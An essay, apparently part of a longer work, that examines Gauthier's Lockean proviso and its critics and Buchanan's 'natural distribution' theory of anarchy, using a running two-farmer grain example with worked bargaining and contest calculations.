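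People remain unequal under the proviso. Lehning notes that it leaves each person with at least as much as she could expect at the previous stage, and that people's initial differences in talent carry through to what they bring to the bargain. Bob arrives with 6 bushels and Ann with 3 because he is the better farmer, and Gauthier thinks a fair starting point should reflect that.

### Torek: liberties instead of rights

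Torek accepts the proviso for the sake of argument and denies that these rights follow from it. His main objection is that Bob's grain took not only his labour but also soil, water and sunlight, which may be scarce. Suppose there is only one good field in the valley. Bob farms it, but if he had never come, Ann would have farmed it and grown 5 bushels instead of 3. Gauthier agrees that Bob does nothing wrong by using the field, since he would have used it in her absence too. But Ann can use the same defence. If she takes 2 bushels from his barn, she has 5, which is no more than she would have had without him. She has not bettered herself at his expense, so she owes him no compensation.

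Torek describes a woman allergic to corn who seizes a neighbour's corn crop, burns it on her own poor land to enrich the soil, and grows wheat there. She wants only the minerals that the corn took from his better soil. Without him, she would have farmed that soil and saved herself the trouble, so again she does not violate the proviso. Torek treats Buchanan's simple world, where goods fall on people from the sky, in the same way. If a good that bounced off Bob's head would have landed on the ground in his absence, Ann would have found it there, so she gains nothing from his existence by taking it.

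So the proviso leaves Ann and Bob free to compete for scarce resources and to resist each other. Torek expects they might settle into mostly defending what they are using and seldom seizing anything from each other, but he says prudence would explain this, not morality. With one good field, the proviso allows both (3, 6), where Ann takes nothing, and (5, 4), where she takes her 2 bushels. The cooperative surplus is 4 in both cases, so the agreement gives Ann 5 in the first and 7 in the second. To choose between these starting points, Gauthier would have to consider who is better at taking and defending grain, which he wanted to exclude.

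Torek objects instead to Gauthier's question of whether Eve violates the proviso by seeking exclusive use of her plot. "Exclusive use" could mean that the others in fact stay off her land, which depends more on what they do than on what she does. Or it could mean that they have a duty to stay off. But only actions can violate a moral rule, so it makes no sense to ask whether their duty violates the proviso, and that duty is also what Gauthier set out to prove.

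Suppose, then, that the others do stay off Eve's land, except for one man, whom Torek calls Proudhon after the French critic of property. He takes some of her crop but compensates her fully for her work and her plans, so she loses nothing. Other islanders may lose if she then farms less intensively, but Proudhon's gain does not come from them, so he isn't taking advantage of them either. Gauthier could answer that Proudhon should pay Eve her price, because people now recognize the land as hers. Torek replies that the proviso compares her situation with how she would fare without Proudhon. Full compensation already includes whatever she could have earned by selling the crop to other people, and she has no claim to the extra amount she might have extracted from Proudhon himself.

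A defender of property could adopt a stronger rule that treats as aggression any interference with land someone is using. Torek objects that this rule would need precise boundaries for what counts as use. If the rule covered everything that owners normally control, including the right to sell and to give away, it would already contain the property rights it was supposed to justify.

Gauthier can accept part of this. Where land is plentiful and neither farmer has made the other worse off, (3, 6) still holds, except that Ann may take grain if she pays for it in full. Torek himself says that his criticism leaves an initial bargaining position in place, though a different one from Gauthier's. But people usually want rules about property because of scarcity, and when land is scarce the proviso doesn't settle the starting point.

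### Hubin and Lambeth: too weak and too strong

The right to one's own body seems easier to defend than the right to land, but Hubin and Lambeth challenge Gauthier's argument for it as well. The argument assumes that anyone who uses another person's powers interferes with that person's own use of them. Hubin and Lambeth imagine a doctor with a drug that puts people in a trance for eight hours and leaves them as rested as sleep would. At night he makes them work in his laboratory. They never find out, and their waking lives go on as they would have without him. He gains and they seem to lose nothing, but he has surely violated their rights.

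Gauthier has a good reply. He measures a person's situation by how far her preferences are satisfied, and people prefer that nobody use their bodies in this way, whether or not they learn of it. So the doctor does make them worse off. Hubin and Lambeth accept that this answers the doctor example, but think the appeal to preferences creates new problems. They also describe a father who stunts his children's development and conditions them to want nothing but to serve him. Since the children get what they want, he has not worsened their situation by Gauthier's measure, although he is plainly exploiting them.

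Preferences can also make innocent behaviour count as a violation. Hubin and Lambeth describe two competitive farmers at opposite ends of a valley. Suppose Ann and Bob are such farmers. Bob enjoys outdoing Ann as much as he would enjoy an extra bushel, and being outdone bothers her as much as losing one. Side by side, their payoffs are (2, 7), although he has never touched anything of hers. He is better off than he would be without her, and she is worse off than she would be without him, so he violates the proviso just by farming well. He would have to compensate her for permission to go on, which gives her bargaining power she has done nothing to earn.

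The economist Robert Frank has argued that successful people owe something to the less successful, who provide them with someone to feel superior to. Hubin and Lambeth answer with two Robinson Crusoes on separate islands, one energetic and one lazy, who both care about doing better than others. Neither knows the other exists. Under the proviso, the energetic one still wrongs the lazy one by working hard. Gauthier says of such a case, but without the competitive preferences, that the outcome, "whatever it might be, could not be unjustified".

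Gauthier responds to the case of the competitive farmers by applying the proviso only to people who take no interest in one another's interests. This seems to exclude envy while still protecting the doctor's victims, since a preference about one's own body is not a preference about anyone else's success. Hubin and Lambeth object that the assumption is unrealistic. People who want to gain in a state of nature have to care about their relative strength. If real people care how they compare with others, a bargain among people who don't may give them no reason to accept its terms. The assumption also fails to protect the father's children, whose preferences are about him because he shaped them that way.

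Two further cases concern people who have already done wrong. A bounty hunter who brings a fugitive back for punishment profits and leaves the fugitive worse off than if nobody had found him. A victim who punishes an attacker may also gain, because the punishment deters others. Both seem to act permissibly, but both violate the proviso. Hubin and Lambeth suggest that Gauthier intends the proviso for a world in which everyone complies, and that this is enough to define a starting point. But it also means that the proviso cannot serve as a general code for the state of nature.

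Gauthier says that he trusts theory over intuition, so he might dismiss all these examples. Hubin and Lambeth respond that some of them also make it doubtful that rational people would bind themselves to his rule. They accept his plan to start the bargain from a situation in which nobody has violated anyone's rights, and count it among the main attractions of his theory. They doubt only that the proviso can determine what those rights are.

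### Whose absence, and for how long

The absence test is simple for two strangers who meet as adults. It becomes unclear when people have shaped each other's lives, because the result depends on how long an absence one imagines. Hubin and Lambeth raise this problem in connection with parents. If absence means the father never existed, his child would not exist either, and he could abuse her terribly before she was worse off than that. If it means he is away only at the moment of the act, the test becomes too strict. Two people who have helped each other for years may compete for an object one afternoon, and the loser would have been better off if the winner had been elsewhere. If the winner also enjoys having won, or gains a reputation from it, she has violated the proviso on this reading.

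The choice between these readings can determine the outcome of the bargain. Suppose Ann taught Bob to farm. He would have 6 bushels if she left the valley this year, but only 2 if she had never lived. If the baseline is that she never lived, she could take 4 of his bushels without making him worse off. They would then bargain from (7, 2) and agree on (9, 4), the same division they would reach from the threat point. If the baseline is that she leaves this year, they bargain from (3, 6), and Bob ends up with 8.

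Almost everyone is in Bob's position to some degree, having learned language and most skills from other people. Rawls thought this made the comparison pointless. In a passage Lehning quotes, Rawls refuses to work out how much better off people are than they would have been outside society, or to adjust their benefits accordingly. Gauthier replies that people are actors with their own preferences and abilities, which they would use for their own ends if nobody else were there. He thinks this gives a basis for judging interaction that is "in no way arbitrary". That is plausible for physical strength, but less so for a skill like surgery, which nobody could learn or practise alone.

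Gauthier sometimes asks how a person would fare "in my absence" and sometimes what she could expect "in the absence of [her] fellows". These tests are equivalent when there are only two people, but they can give different results when there are three. Hubin and Lambeth imagine an area with only two slave owners, one cruel and the other even worse. If the cruel one disappeared, the worse one would own his slaves. The cruel owner's slaves are therefore better off than they would be in his absence, so his treatment of them does not violate the proviso as Gauthier states it.

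Suppose a third person, Carl, would take 4 of Bob's 6 bushels if Ann were not in the valley. Ann's presence keeps Carl away, and she takes 3 bushels from Bob herself.

| Who is absent | What Bob would have | May Ann take 3 bushels? | Starting point | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann only | 2 | Yes, he keeps 3 | (6, 3) | (8, 5) |
| Everyone except Bob | 6 | No, he loses 3 | (3, 6) | (5, 8) |

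Protection from Carl is a benefit of cooperation, so the bargain should divide it. Ann might say that she deserves something for keeping him away, but she should not take it before the bargain begins.

Always removing everyone else would not fix the test. Suppose Bob is a blacksmith who earns 6 bushels by mending tools for a hundred neighbours. If only Ann were absent, he would still earn nearly as much. If everyone were absent, he would have no customers and almost nothing to eat, so Ann could take most of his earnings and leave him no worse off than that. Removing only Ann therefore protects the blacksmith but not the farmer whom Carl threatens, while removing everyone protects the farmer but not the blacksmith. Gauthier could try to remove only the people who would prey on Bob and leave his customers in place, but he would first have to know who counts as a predator, which the absence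 test was supposed to determine.

### Whether the proviso brings morality in early

Lehning finds it odd that, in a theory called morals by agreement, people's rights should be settled before they agree on anything. Gauthier openly accepts that people bring their rights to the bargaining table, and he warns that his theory's title could mislead readers on this point. His position again raises the worry that he has used morality to set up the agreement that should produce it. Binmore makes the related complaint that Gauthier's criteria are ad hoc.

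According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism, contractarians can defend such conditions either as part of what it means to be rational or on strategic grounds. Gauthier's claim that people will not keep a coerced bargain is a strategic defence, limited by Ann's strength. He also has an argument from impartiality, which Lehning sets out. It supposes an ideal actor who wants to do as well as possible but doesn't know which member of society she is. She would not permit anyone to gain at another's expense, because she might be the one who loses. She would also want as much freedom as possible to pursue her interests. Gauthier claims that the proviso satisfies both aims, because it is the weakest constraint that keeps interaction mutually beneficial, as far as possible, and the strongest that still leaves people free to advance their own interests.

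This argument shows that the proviso is impartial in one sense, but it does little to answer the charge. Ann knows that she is Ann, and unless she already cares about impartiality, she has no reason to choose as if she didn't know it. The ideal actor's choice also depends on what she counts as a loss. Rawls uses a similar device and, on Gauthier's reading, reaches a principle that makes the worst-off person's total as large as possible, without first reserving for people what they could have had on their own. Gauthier's actor protects what each person would have in the others' absence because Gauthier has already made that the baseline for measuring gain and loss.

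Lehning's remedy is for the parties to make two agreements, first about their rights and then about how to divide the surplus. This would make the theory contractarian from the beginning. But the first agreement needs its own disagreement point, and the proviso is not available there to exclude force. If Ann and Bob are raiding each other when they discuss their rights, that point is (4, 1).

### People with little to contribute

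A person with little to offer fares badly under the proviso for two reasons. First, Gauthier's argument for accepting it applies only between people who expect to gain from cooperating. Second, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, contractarian theories generally require each party to add something to what people produce together, or at least to be able to disrupt it. This requirement threatens to leave out severely disabled people, the global poor and animals, and the entry cites Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum among those who find that completely unacceptable.

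Suppose Bob is injured and can never farm again, but still has 6 bushels in his barn. Ann has nothing to gain from working with him, so she has no reason to observe the proviso, and he is too weak to stop her from taking his grain. Even if she does observe it, he is safe only until the grain runs out. He would then starve even if she were absent, so letting him starve does not make him worse off.

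Gauthier could say that people usually care about their injured neighbours and that his theory doesn't stop them from helping. That is true, but the help would then depend on whether somebody happens to care. He could also point out that any farmer might be injured one day, so Ann and Bob would both have wanted to agree on mutual insurance while they were healthy. This reply is better, and it covers accidents among people who were once productive, but it doesn't cover someone who has been unable to contribute from birth, because the others never had a selfish reason to insure her.

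### Later versions

Gauthier returned to his theory in "Twenty-Five On" (2013). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, his account of rationality changed along with the new rule about proportionate gains. The parties are now rational cooperators rather than constrained maximizers. They look for a Pareto-optimal outcome, one that nobody could improve for one party without making another worse off. Gauthier gives them no motive beyond self-interest, and holds that it is irrational for them to leave the benefits of cooperation unused.

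This gives Ann and Bob a reason to stop raiding, since raiding wastes grain, but it doesn't determine which bargain they should reach afterwards. Both (5, 8) and (8, 5) use all 13 bushels, so neither person can gain unless the other loses, and both outcomes are Pareto-optimal. The rule about proportionate gains doesn't determine the bargain either, since it gives Ann 5 bushels if they measure gains from peace and 8 if they measure them from raiding. So the revised theory still needs something like the proviso, and a reason for Ann to accept it.

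In 2016, Jan Narveson claimed instead that the proviso is the content of the agreement. On this view, people are bargaining for a promise not to gain by making others worse off, so they do not need to observe the proviso before they bargain. That would answer the charge that Gauthier brings morality in before the agreement. It also fits the libertarian position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry associates with Narveson, in which people accept moral rules mainly because they fear one another and only secondarily for the benefits of working together.

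The proviso alone would leave Ann worse off, because she has 4 bushels while she and Bob raid each other and would have 3 if they left each other alone. She will accept it only if Bob gives her at least one bushel in return, or if it comes with a share of the gains from cooperation. If they were equally good at raiding, both would gain by giving it up, and they could agree on the proviso and nothing more.

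## Buchanan's natural distribution: the balance of raiding and defence

In Buchanan's account, Ann and Bob raid each other until neither can do better by raiding or guarding more or less. Any agreement must start from what each of them then has, and Buchanan doesn't require either to give anything up before they bargain.

In *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan (1975) set out to explain how law and property could arise among self-interested people who are not equals. His earlier book with the economist Gordon Tullock, *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), was about the political rules that people would agree to. It assumed that people already had definite rights and were unsure how the rules would affect them later, which would incline them towards fair ones. By 1975 Buchanan thought that a theory of conflict could not take rights for granted. He gives the example of Robin Hood and Little John,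 who meet in the middle of a footbridge that only one man can cross at a time. No natural rule determines who should back up, and until they settle who has the right of way, neither has anything to sell to the other.

### Winston Bush and the workshops on anarchy

Buchanan took the idea of a natural distribution from Winston Bush, a colleague at Virginia Polytechnic Institute. In 1972 Bush helped organize weekly workshops at which the economists there took turns presenting papers on anarchy. Liberty Matters' *James Buchanan and the Economics of Anarchy* quotes Buchanan's recollection that he never took part so fully in a joint research effort before or after. Tullock edited two volumes of the papers. In a foreword to the 2018 edition of Stringham's *Anarchy, State and Public Choice* (2005), Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela trace the group's interest in anarchy to the unrest over civil rights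 and the Vietnam War.

Bush's paper "Individual welfare in anarchy" presents a mathematical model of people who live without a state and can either respect one another's property or prey on it. According to Mises Daily's summary, they spend too much on predation and both sides end up worse off. Bush and Lawrence Mayer published a later version in 1974. Hobbes had described anarchy as a war of all against all, and Bush's contribution was to treat that war as having a definite outcome that an economist could calculate and use as the baseline for a contract. Buchanan dedicated *The Limits of Liberty* to Bush's memory.

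### How raiding settles down

The fourth chapter of the book, available on Econlib as *Constitutional Contract*, begins with two people on separate islands. Each works until a little more food is no longer worth the effort. Neither has or needs any rights, because there is nobody to dispute anything with.

Buchanan then puts both people on one island. They now have to share the land, which makes it harder for each to produce food, and anyone who stores food has to hide or guard it. But each can now live partly by taking what the other has stored. Someone who is good at growing food may be bad at stealing or protecting it, so the better farmer need not end up with more food.

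In Buchanan's example, one person exerts six units of effort to get ten units of bananas, and the other exerts five units to get twelve. They leave each other alone, but this cannot last, because either does better by raiding if he expects the other to stay peaceful. The other then has a reason to guard his food and to raid in return, and each keeps adjusting until neither would gain by changing his behaviour. At that point, each may be dividing his effort among producing, taking and guarding. The natural distribution is what each person then has.

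Buchanan stresses that people cannot reach the natural distribution by contract, because until they reach it they don't know what they are bargaining from. He also denies that it is chaotic, since each person can predict fairly closely how much he will have left after the raids, even though nobody recognizes his right to any of it. For Buchanan, this predictability is enough for bargaining to start.

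### A contest for nine bushels

Buchanan argues with diagrams and doesn't give a formula. We can illustrate how raiding could bring Ann and Bob to (4, 1) with a simple contest that isn't part of his own model. Suppose that they fight over all 9 bushels, regardless of who grew them, and that each person's share of the grain equals their share of the total fighting effort. Ann gives up 1 bushel for each unit of effort and Bob gives up 2, because she is better at fighting.

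Write *x* for Ann's effort and *y* for Bob's. Ann's net payoff is

9x / (x + y) − x

and Bob's is

9y / (x + y) − 2y

Ann adds effort as long as another unit brings in more grain than it uses up. Her gain from a little more effort is 9y/(x + y)² per unit, so she stops where this equals 1. Bob stops where 9x/(x + y)² equals 2. Dividing one condition by the other shows that Ann's effort must be twice Bob's, and substituting this into either condition gives efforts of 2 for Ann and 1 for Bob.

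| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a unit of effort | 1 | 2 |
| Effort | 2 | 1 |
| Share of the grain | 6 | 3 |
| Total cost of effort | 2 | 2 |
| Net payoff | 4 | 1 |

Neither Ann nor Bob would net more by changing their own effort. Ann would net 3.5 bushels if she cut her effort to 1 unit and 3.75 if she raised it to 3 units. Bob would net 0.8 bushels with half a unit of effort and 0.5 with two units.

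The same steps work for any stock of grain and any costs. If the contested stock is *V*, and a unit of effort costs Ann *c* and Bob *d*, their net payoffs are

Ann: V × (d / (c + d))²

Bob: V × (c / (c + d))²

Each person's net payoff is therefore the contested stock times the square of the other person's share of the combined unit costs. Ann's net payoff is 9 × (2/3)² = 4, and Bob's is 9 × (1/3)² = 1.

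The formula doesn't depend on who grew the grain. If Bob had grown all 9 bushels and Ann none, they would still end up at (4, 1). Relative strength also affects how much they waste. Two equally good fighters would waste half the stock and keep a quarter each, but if one were much stronger than the other, they would waste hardly any. Peace therefore saves the most grain in total when the two are equally strong, and the least when one is so strong that he has little to fear from war.

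The contest leaves out two things that matter in Buchanan's account. It fixes the harvest at 9 bushels, but people who expect thieves may put less work into their fields. It also treats attack and defence as a single activity. Guarding a barn is probably easier than breaking into one, in which case Bob would keep more of what he grew and the natural distribution would be closer to (3, 6).

### The disarmament contract

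At the natural distribution, Ann and Bob each spend 2 bushels' worth of effort to hold on to shares that they could keep for nothing if both stopped. Both can therefore gain from what Buchanan considers the most basic agreement, a mutual reduction in arms. If both stop fighting and keep the same shares, they save 4 bushels in total and end up with (6, 3). If each instead cut their effort by half, the shares would stay the same and each would save 1 bushel.

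In this first contract, Ann and Bob trade only changes in their conduct. Each fights less because the other does, and neither can gain by fighting less alone. Buchanan points out that they need not accept each other's claim to the grain as legitimate, before or after they sign. He still regards the contract as the beginning of law, because two people have accepted limits on what they may do.

The natural distribution doesn't determine how the parties divide what they save by not fighting. Carroll (2006), in *On Scepticism, Neutrality and the Social Contract*, uses a cake to explain why. If two people could fight over the cake without using any of it up, and one had a 70 per cent chance of winning it all, a 70–30 split would simply replace the expected result of the fight. But real fighting uses up some of the cake, and the part that peace saves would not exist if they fought, so the expected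 result of the fight cannot show who should get that part.

Carroll sees no reason for anyone to agree to divide the savings by imagining a second fight over them, then a third over whatever the second would have wasted, and so on. By Carroll's calculation, this would divide the savings in the same proportion as the natural distribution. Ann would get four fifths of the 8 bushels that peace and cooperation add, which would bring her to 10.4 and leave Bob with 2.6, and Bob certainly has no reason to agree to that. If talks broke down, they would fight over all the grain, not just the savings. Dividing the gain therefore requires a bargaining rule, and both Nash's rule and Gauthier's split it equally.

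### Payment before peace

Disarmament does not settle who owns what. An obvious rule, roughly Locke's, is that people own what they produce. Buchanan gives this rule no special standing. In his theory, the natural distribution is the only distinctive position before a contract, and people will adopt Locke's rule only if it leaves all of them better off than they are under the natural distribution.

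Ann would be worse off, with 3 bushels instead of 4. Buchanan lists several reasons someone can prefer anarchy to living on his own produce. He may be bad at farming or have poor land. The other person may have scruples about stealing that he doesn't share, or may value freedom of action so much that he gives up the protection of his goods for it.

Buchanan argues that in such a case some goods have to change hands before a mutual promise to leave each other alone will be enough. He describes two people, a producer who doesn't find it worthwhile to guard his stores and a thief who does best by stealing. If the producer hands over enough goods at the start, the thief can do better by farming with them than by stealing without them. Both then have a reason to respect what the other produces.

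Bob must give Ann more than 1 bushel, or she will prefer to go on raiding, and less than 5, or he will. A transfer of 3 bushels takes them from (3, 6) to (6, 3), the distribution they also reach by disarming at their fighting shares. The transfer depends on Ann's ability to raid, so although it looks like redistribution from rich to poor, Bob would owe her nothing if she were both poor and weak.

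Locke's rule has a better chance when people are closely matched. If Ann and Bob were equally good at fighting, each would net 2.25 bushels, and both would prefer (3, 6). In the contest, both still prefer it until Bob's unit cost reaches about 1.37 times Ann's. Buchanan suggests that people in this position might well settle on keeping what they produce, because the rule is simple and everybody can see it. He relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that people who cannot easily communicate tend to choose whichever solution stands out. He also suspects that the rule's prominence in the history of political thought may rest on an unstated assumption that men are naturally equal.

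The suggestion is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the balance of force. If Ann and Bob are equally strong and bargain over the 9 bushels, an equal split of the gains gives each 4.5, and Ann has no reason to stop at 3 if she can hold out for more. She might accept Locke's rule because it is obvious, or because haggling is tedious, which Buchanan also mentions.

### Rights, enforcement and trade

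Once any transfer has taken place, the parties can agree on positive rights, which settle who may use which goods and land and who may keep others out. Buchanan includes political rules in the same settlement, covering what the group will provide for everyone, how it will make such decisions, and who will pay. These terms can take the place of a transfer. Someone who does nearly as well in anarchy as under simple disarmament might still sign if the contract included progressive income taxes and he expected to earn less than most people. His claim on some of what richer people earn would come from the contract, not from any principle that the rich ought to help the poor. Under the same contract, the rich could expect others to respect their property.

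The contract also has to provide for its own enforcement. The prospect of renewed raiding can deter two people from cheating each other, but Buchanan doubts that it works in a large group, a doubt he later repeated in criticizing Gauthier. His contract therefore includes police, which weakens Gauthier's objection that victims won't voluntarily keep a coerced bargain.

Buchanan compares the enforcer to an umpire whom two boys choose before a game of marbles. The boys decide how to divide the marbles and which rules to play by, and the umpire only enforces what they decided. In the same way, the state enforces rights but doesn't define them. Unlike an unarmed umpire, though, an agency strong enough to hold Ann and Bob to their contract is also strong enough to take their grain, and Buchanan admits that there is no obvious and effective way to restrain it. If running the agency also uses up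 more than the 4 bushels that disarmament saves, and Ann and Bob have no further use for it, they might as well go on fighting.

Ordinary trade comes last in Buchanan's account. He used to buy watermelons from a stranger at a roadside stand near Blacksburg. The sale took seconds because both agreed that the melons belonged to the seller and the money to Buchanan. If Buchanan had believed a farmer had left the melons for anyone to take, he would have been reluctant to pay, even if he thought they were worth the price.

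For Ann and Bob, later exchange means the cooperation that raises their total from 9 bushels to 13. If they start from (6, 3), the surplus is 4 and each gains 2, so they end at (8, 5). They would reach the same agreement in a single bargain from (4, 1), because an equal split at each stage preserves the 3-bushel lead Ann had when they were raiding.

### Which kinds of force count

Starting from the natural distribution does rule out some uses of force. Suppose Ann threatens to fight with 3 units of effort instead of 2 if the talks fail. With Bob's effort still at 1, she would net 3.75 bushels and he would net 0.25. She would lose a quarter of a bushel and he would lose three quarters, so if he believed her, her share of the final 13 would rise from 8 to 8.25. But Bob knows that if the talks did fail, she would do better to fight with 2 units. The threat point of (2, −3) is ruled out for the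 same reason.

Ann does benefit from the raids she would actually carry out. Fighting takes her half as much effort as it takes Bob, and this alone puts her ahead of him, though he grew twice as much grain. Scruples are also a disadvantage. If Bob thought it wrong to fight over grain, even to protect his own, Ann could take everything with almost no effort. The bargain would then start near (9, 0) and end with about 11 bushels for her and about 2 for him.

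Carroll accepts this and defends Buchanan's starting point against Gauthier's. He imagines productive workers who pay raiders to leave them alone. If the workers would stop paying once the raiders attacked, then the raiders can be expected to attack once the workers stop paying. Both sides could then use force, and Carroll sees no reason to assume that only one would. This seems right about what the raiders would do, but it doesn't settle whether the result is just.

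### Why Buchanan refuses an outside standard

Buchanan declines to say that Bob deserves the grain he grew, because he rejects the idea that there is truth in politics to be discovered. In his view, people differ about what they want from the group just as they differ about what they want from a shop, and politics is a way of settling those differences. Buchanan thinks an observer who ranks social arrangements by his own values is playing God, because he gives his own preferences more weight than other people's. Since each person counts equally, agreement is the only criterion left. A situation is good to the extent that it lets people get what they want, subject to everyone's consent.

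If Buchanan is right, an observer who prefers (5, 8) to (8, 5) because Bob did most of the farming is only reporting a preference, which Ann doesn't share. On his view, the most anyone can say in favour of (8, 5) is that Ann and Bob would both accept it in place of raiding.

Buchanan's criterion, as he states it, is hard to apply to the disarmament contract. He calls an outcome good when people respond freely "within the minimally required conditions of mutual tolerance and respect", and two people who are robbing each other don't meet those conditions. So either the criterion doesn't apply to the contract, or Buchanan has to relax it until consent under the threat of more raids is good enough. In his foreword to Buchanan's book, Hartmut Kliemt says that Buchanan's deepest concern is respect for individual autonomy, which Kliemt considers closer to Kant than to Hobbes. That makes it harder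 to see why the terms of an agreement should depend so much on a fight in which nobody respected anyone's autonomy.

Buchanan answers part of this by arguing that counting each person for one requires the state to protect everyone's rights equally, whatever those rights are, but doesn't require everyone to have the same rights. But this covers how the contract is enforced, not the position from which people negotiated it.

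A better defence is that the fourth chapter is mainly explanatory. Buchanan calls his account of the contract an "as if" model, which doesn't depend on what happened in history, and he wants to show that even unequal and selfish people could be expected to create a system of rights. He thinks this gives freedom a firmer foundation than a theory that assumes equality and fails once people are shown to be unequal. He admits that he may not have escaped every normative influence. The natural distribution is a reasonable starting point for an explanation, because Ann won't sign anything that leaves her with less than 4 bushels, but it doesn't follow that she is entitled to the 8 she ends up with.

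### Anarchy in the laboratory

Buchanan came to doubt that his explanation fit how people behave. Liberty Matters quotes him writing in 2004 that the group had perhaps been too ready to treat Bush's and Tullock's assumptions about behaviour as established fact. He thought their pessimism had kept them from working out what an orderly anarchy would look like. The younger economists in Stringham's volume similarly objected to the assumption that people behave opportunistically without a government but not when they are running one.

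Powell and Wilson (2008), in *An experimental investigation of Hobbesian jungles*, note that hardly any evidence survives of how people behaved in a state of nature, if there ever was one. So they created one in a laboratory and measured economic efficiency, the share of the possible gain that participants achieved. They also tested Buchanan's conjecture that people would unanimously agree to a contract against theft. Boettke and Candela cite the experiment as evidence that people cooperate more under anarchy than economists had imagined. If so, the waste in a real state of nature may be smaller than the 4 bushels that Ann and Bob lose, and the gain from a contract would be smaller too.

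Buchanan's own argument explains why a simple ban on theft might not win a unanimous vote. Ann would vote against it unless Bob paid her first, and one person in her position is enough to block the contract. A failed vote would therefore not refute Buchanan unless the participants had also been free to offer such payments. A unanimous vote for a simple ban would suggest either that nobody in the group was doing well out of theft or that some people cared about more than their winnings.

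Bruner and Boyce (2013), in *Voluntary Contributions to Property Rights*, tested a situation closer to the problem of enforcement. Their participants competed in a contest under anarchy and could contribute to a system of property rights that would protect them. The predicted outcome was a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone, and the natural distribution is defined in the same way. When participants could not commit themselves in advance, they contributed nothing, as predicted. This supports Buchanan's view that people who would all benefit from secure property will not provide it by separate voluntary efforts, but it doesn't show that they divide goods according to strength.

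*Security of Property as a Public Good* is harder to fit into the theory. It reports experiments on protecting property in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States. The security of property varied with the institutions the researchers set up, as an economist would expect, but there were also clear differences between the countries. Participants from places where people trust one another more, or feel safer, were more likely to refrain from theft at the start.

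Those participants had grown up with laws and police and brought their habits into the laboratory, so their behaviour is poor evidence about people who have never known either. But it suggests that the balance of raiding and defence depends on more than the resources that fighting uses up. Buchanan allows for this in a note, saying that if something in human nature inhibits theft, the natural equilibrium coincides with the position in which nobody raids. For Ann and Bob that position is (3, 6). Among people who don't steal, Buchanan would therefore begin the bargain exactly where Gauthier does, but without a proviso.

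## Buchanan on shifting power, renegotiation and the slavery contract

The settlement at (8, 5) reflects how well Ann and Bob could fight when they made it. But people fall ill, buy weapons or leave their land to their children, so the balance of force behind a contract can change while its terms stay the same. Buchanan takes up this problem in "Continuing Contract and the Status Quo", the fifth chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*.

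### Why an inherited contract loses its hold

Critics of contract theories often point out that nobody now alive signed the original contract, and Buchanan agrees that this matters morally. Someone who gave her word may feel bound by terms she now thinks unfair, but her children promised nothing. He suggests that people judge inherited rules as if they were the outcome of a continuous negotiation. Each person compares her position with her renegotiation expectations, meaning what she could expect if the present contract lapsed and everyone negotiated a new one. She is more likely to comply if her position falls within the limits of those expectations.

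Buchanan imagines that at first only 0.001 per cent of behaviour violates the contract. Then sons take over their fathers' positions. They feel less bound by the old terms, and some could expect better terms from renegotiation. With the same spending on enforcement, violations might rise to 0.01 per cent. The community can respond by enforcing the old terms more strictly or by renegotiating them, and Buchanan thinks that in practice it may have to renegotiate.

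This argument relies on more than self-interest. Buchanan concedes that, on strictly economic grounds, a person has no more reason to break rules that treat him badly than rules that treat him well, since he gains from breaking either kind if he isn't caught. So unfavourable terms must cause more violations by weakening people's moral restraint. This is plausible and resembles Gauthier's claim that people won't voluntarily keep a coerced bargain. But in Gauthier's account Bob compares the treaty with what he would get if Ann had never raided him, whereas in Buchanan's he compares it with what he could get out of her now.

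### How the split moves with power

The contest over 9 bushels shows how far the terms can move. Keep Ann's cost per unit of effort at 1 and call Bob's cost *d*. While they are raiding each other, Ann has 9(d − 1)/(d + 1) bushels more than Bob, and an equal split of the surplus preserves that lead. So out of the 13 bushels they produce together, Ann gets

6.5 + 4.5 × (d − 1)/(d + 1)

| Bob's cost of effort | Ann and Bob without agreement | Surplus | Ann and Bob with agreement |
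|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.25, 2.25) | 8.5 | (6.5, 6.5) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | 8 | (8, 5) |
| 8 | (7.11, 0.11) | 5.78 | (10, 3) |

Bob is the better farmer in every row, and only his ability to fight has changed.

Suppose Ann and Bob are living under the (8, 5) agreement when Bob's cost falls to 1. He still prefers the agreement to permanent raiding, which would give him 2.25. But if a single harvest of raiding would bring Ann back to negotiate, he would lose 2.75 bushels that year and gain 1.5 in every later year, so he would be ahead after two more harvests. Ann would lose 5.75 in the year of raiding and get the worse terms afterwards, so she does better to offer him 6.5 at once.

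This is how Buchanan explains voluntary redistribution. The agreement at (8, 5) already uses all 13 bushels, so Bob can gain only if Ann gives some up. She might still consent, because her 8 bushels are worth less to her if she could lose them. Looking only at the next harvest, she should prefer a certain 6.5 if she thinks the chance of a return to raiding is above about 26 per cent.

The same reasoning works against Bob if he is injured and his cost rises to 8. Ann would then lose less than 1 bushel in a harvest of raiding, and the new terms would bring her 2 more every year. Bob would lose nearly 5 bushels in the year of raiding, so he has good reason to give up 2 without a fight.

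Buchanan's own example is less exact. Two people, A and B, would have 10 and 2 units in anarchy, and their contract gives them 15 and 7. A later comes to think that each would have 6 units in anarchy. Buchanan suggests that A might then accept 13 and 9. An equal split of the gains from the new starting point would give each of them 11, so A concedes only half of what he would give up in a new bargain. He concedes something because he could lose 9 units if the contract broke down, whereas B could lose only 1. Buchanan speaks of a set of renegotiation expectations, and presumably several divisions would fall within it. That makes the test easier to pass, because existing terms can differ a good deal from a new bargain before anyone is likely to reject them.

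In a large society, A need not fear any one neighbour as long as the state protects his 15 units. Buchanan thinks the state may become reluctant to do so as people's rights move further from the balance of force. He expects owners of inherited land to worry about this more than people who live by their skills, because owning land is little indication of how someone would fare in a struggle or a new negotiation. Some skills, such as a concertmaster's, would also be worthless in anarchy. Buchanan uses this to explain why heirs to great fortunes sometimes call for reform in the name of justice. They may be protecting themselves, perhaps without realizing it. The explanation is hard to test, since an heir who cared only about justice would call for the same reforms.

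### Reform that starts "from here"

Buchanan insists that every reform must begin with the status quo, the pattern of behaviour and holdings in force now. In his words, "we start from here". He denies that this amounts to a defence of existing arrangements, and remarks that almost everyone would privately prefer something different. Existing rights are special only because they exist, and they are the only rights a state could enforce.

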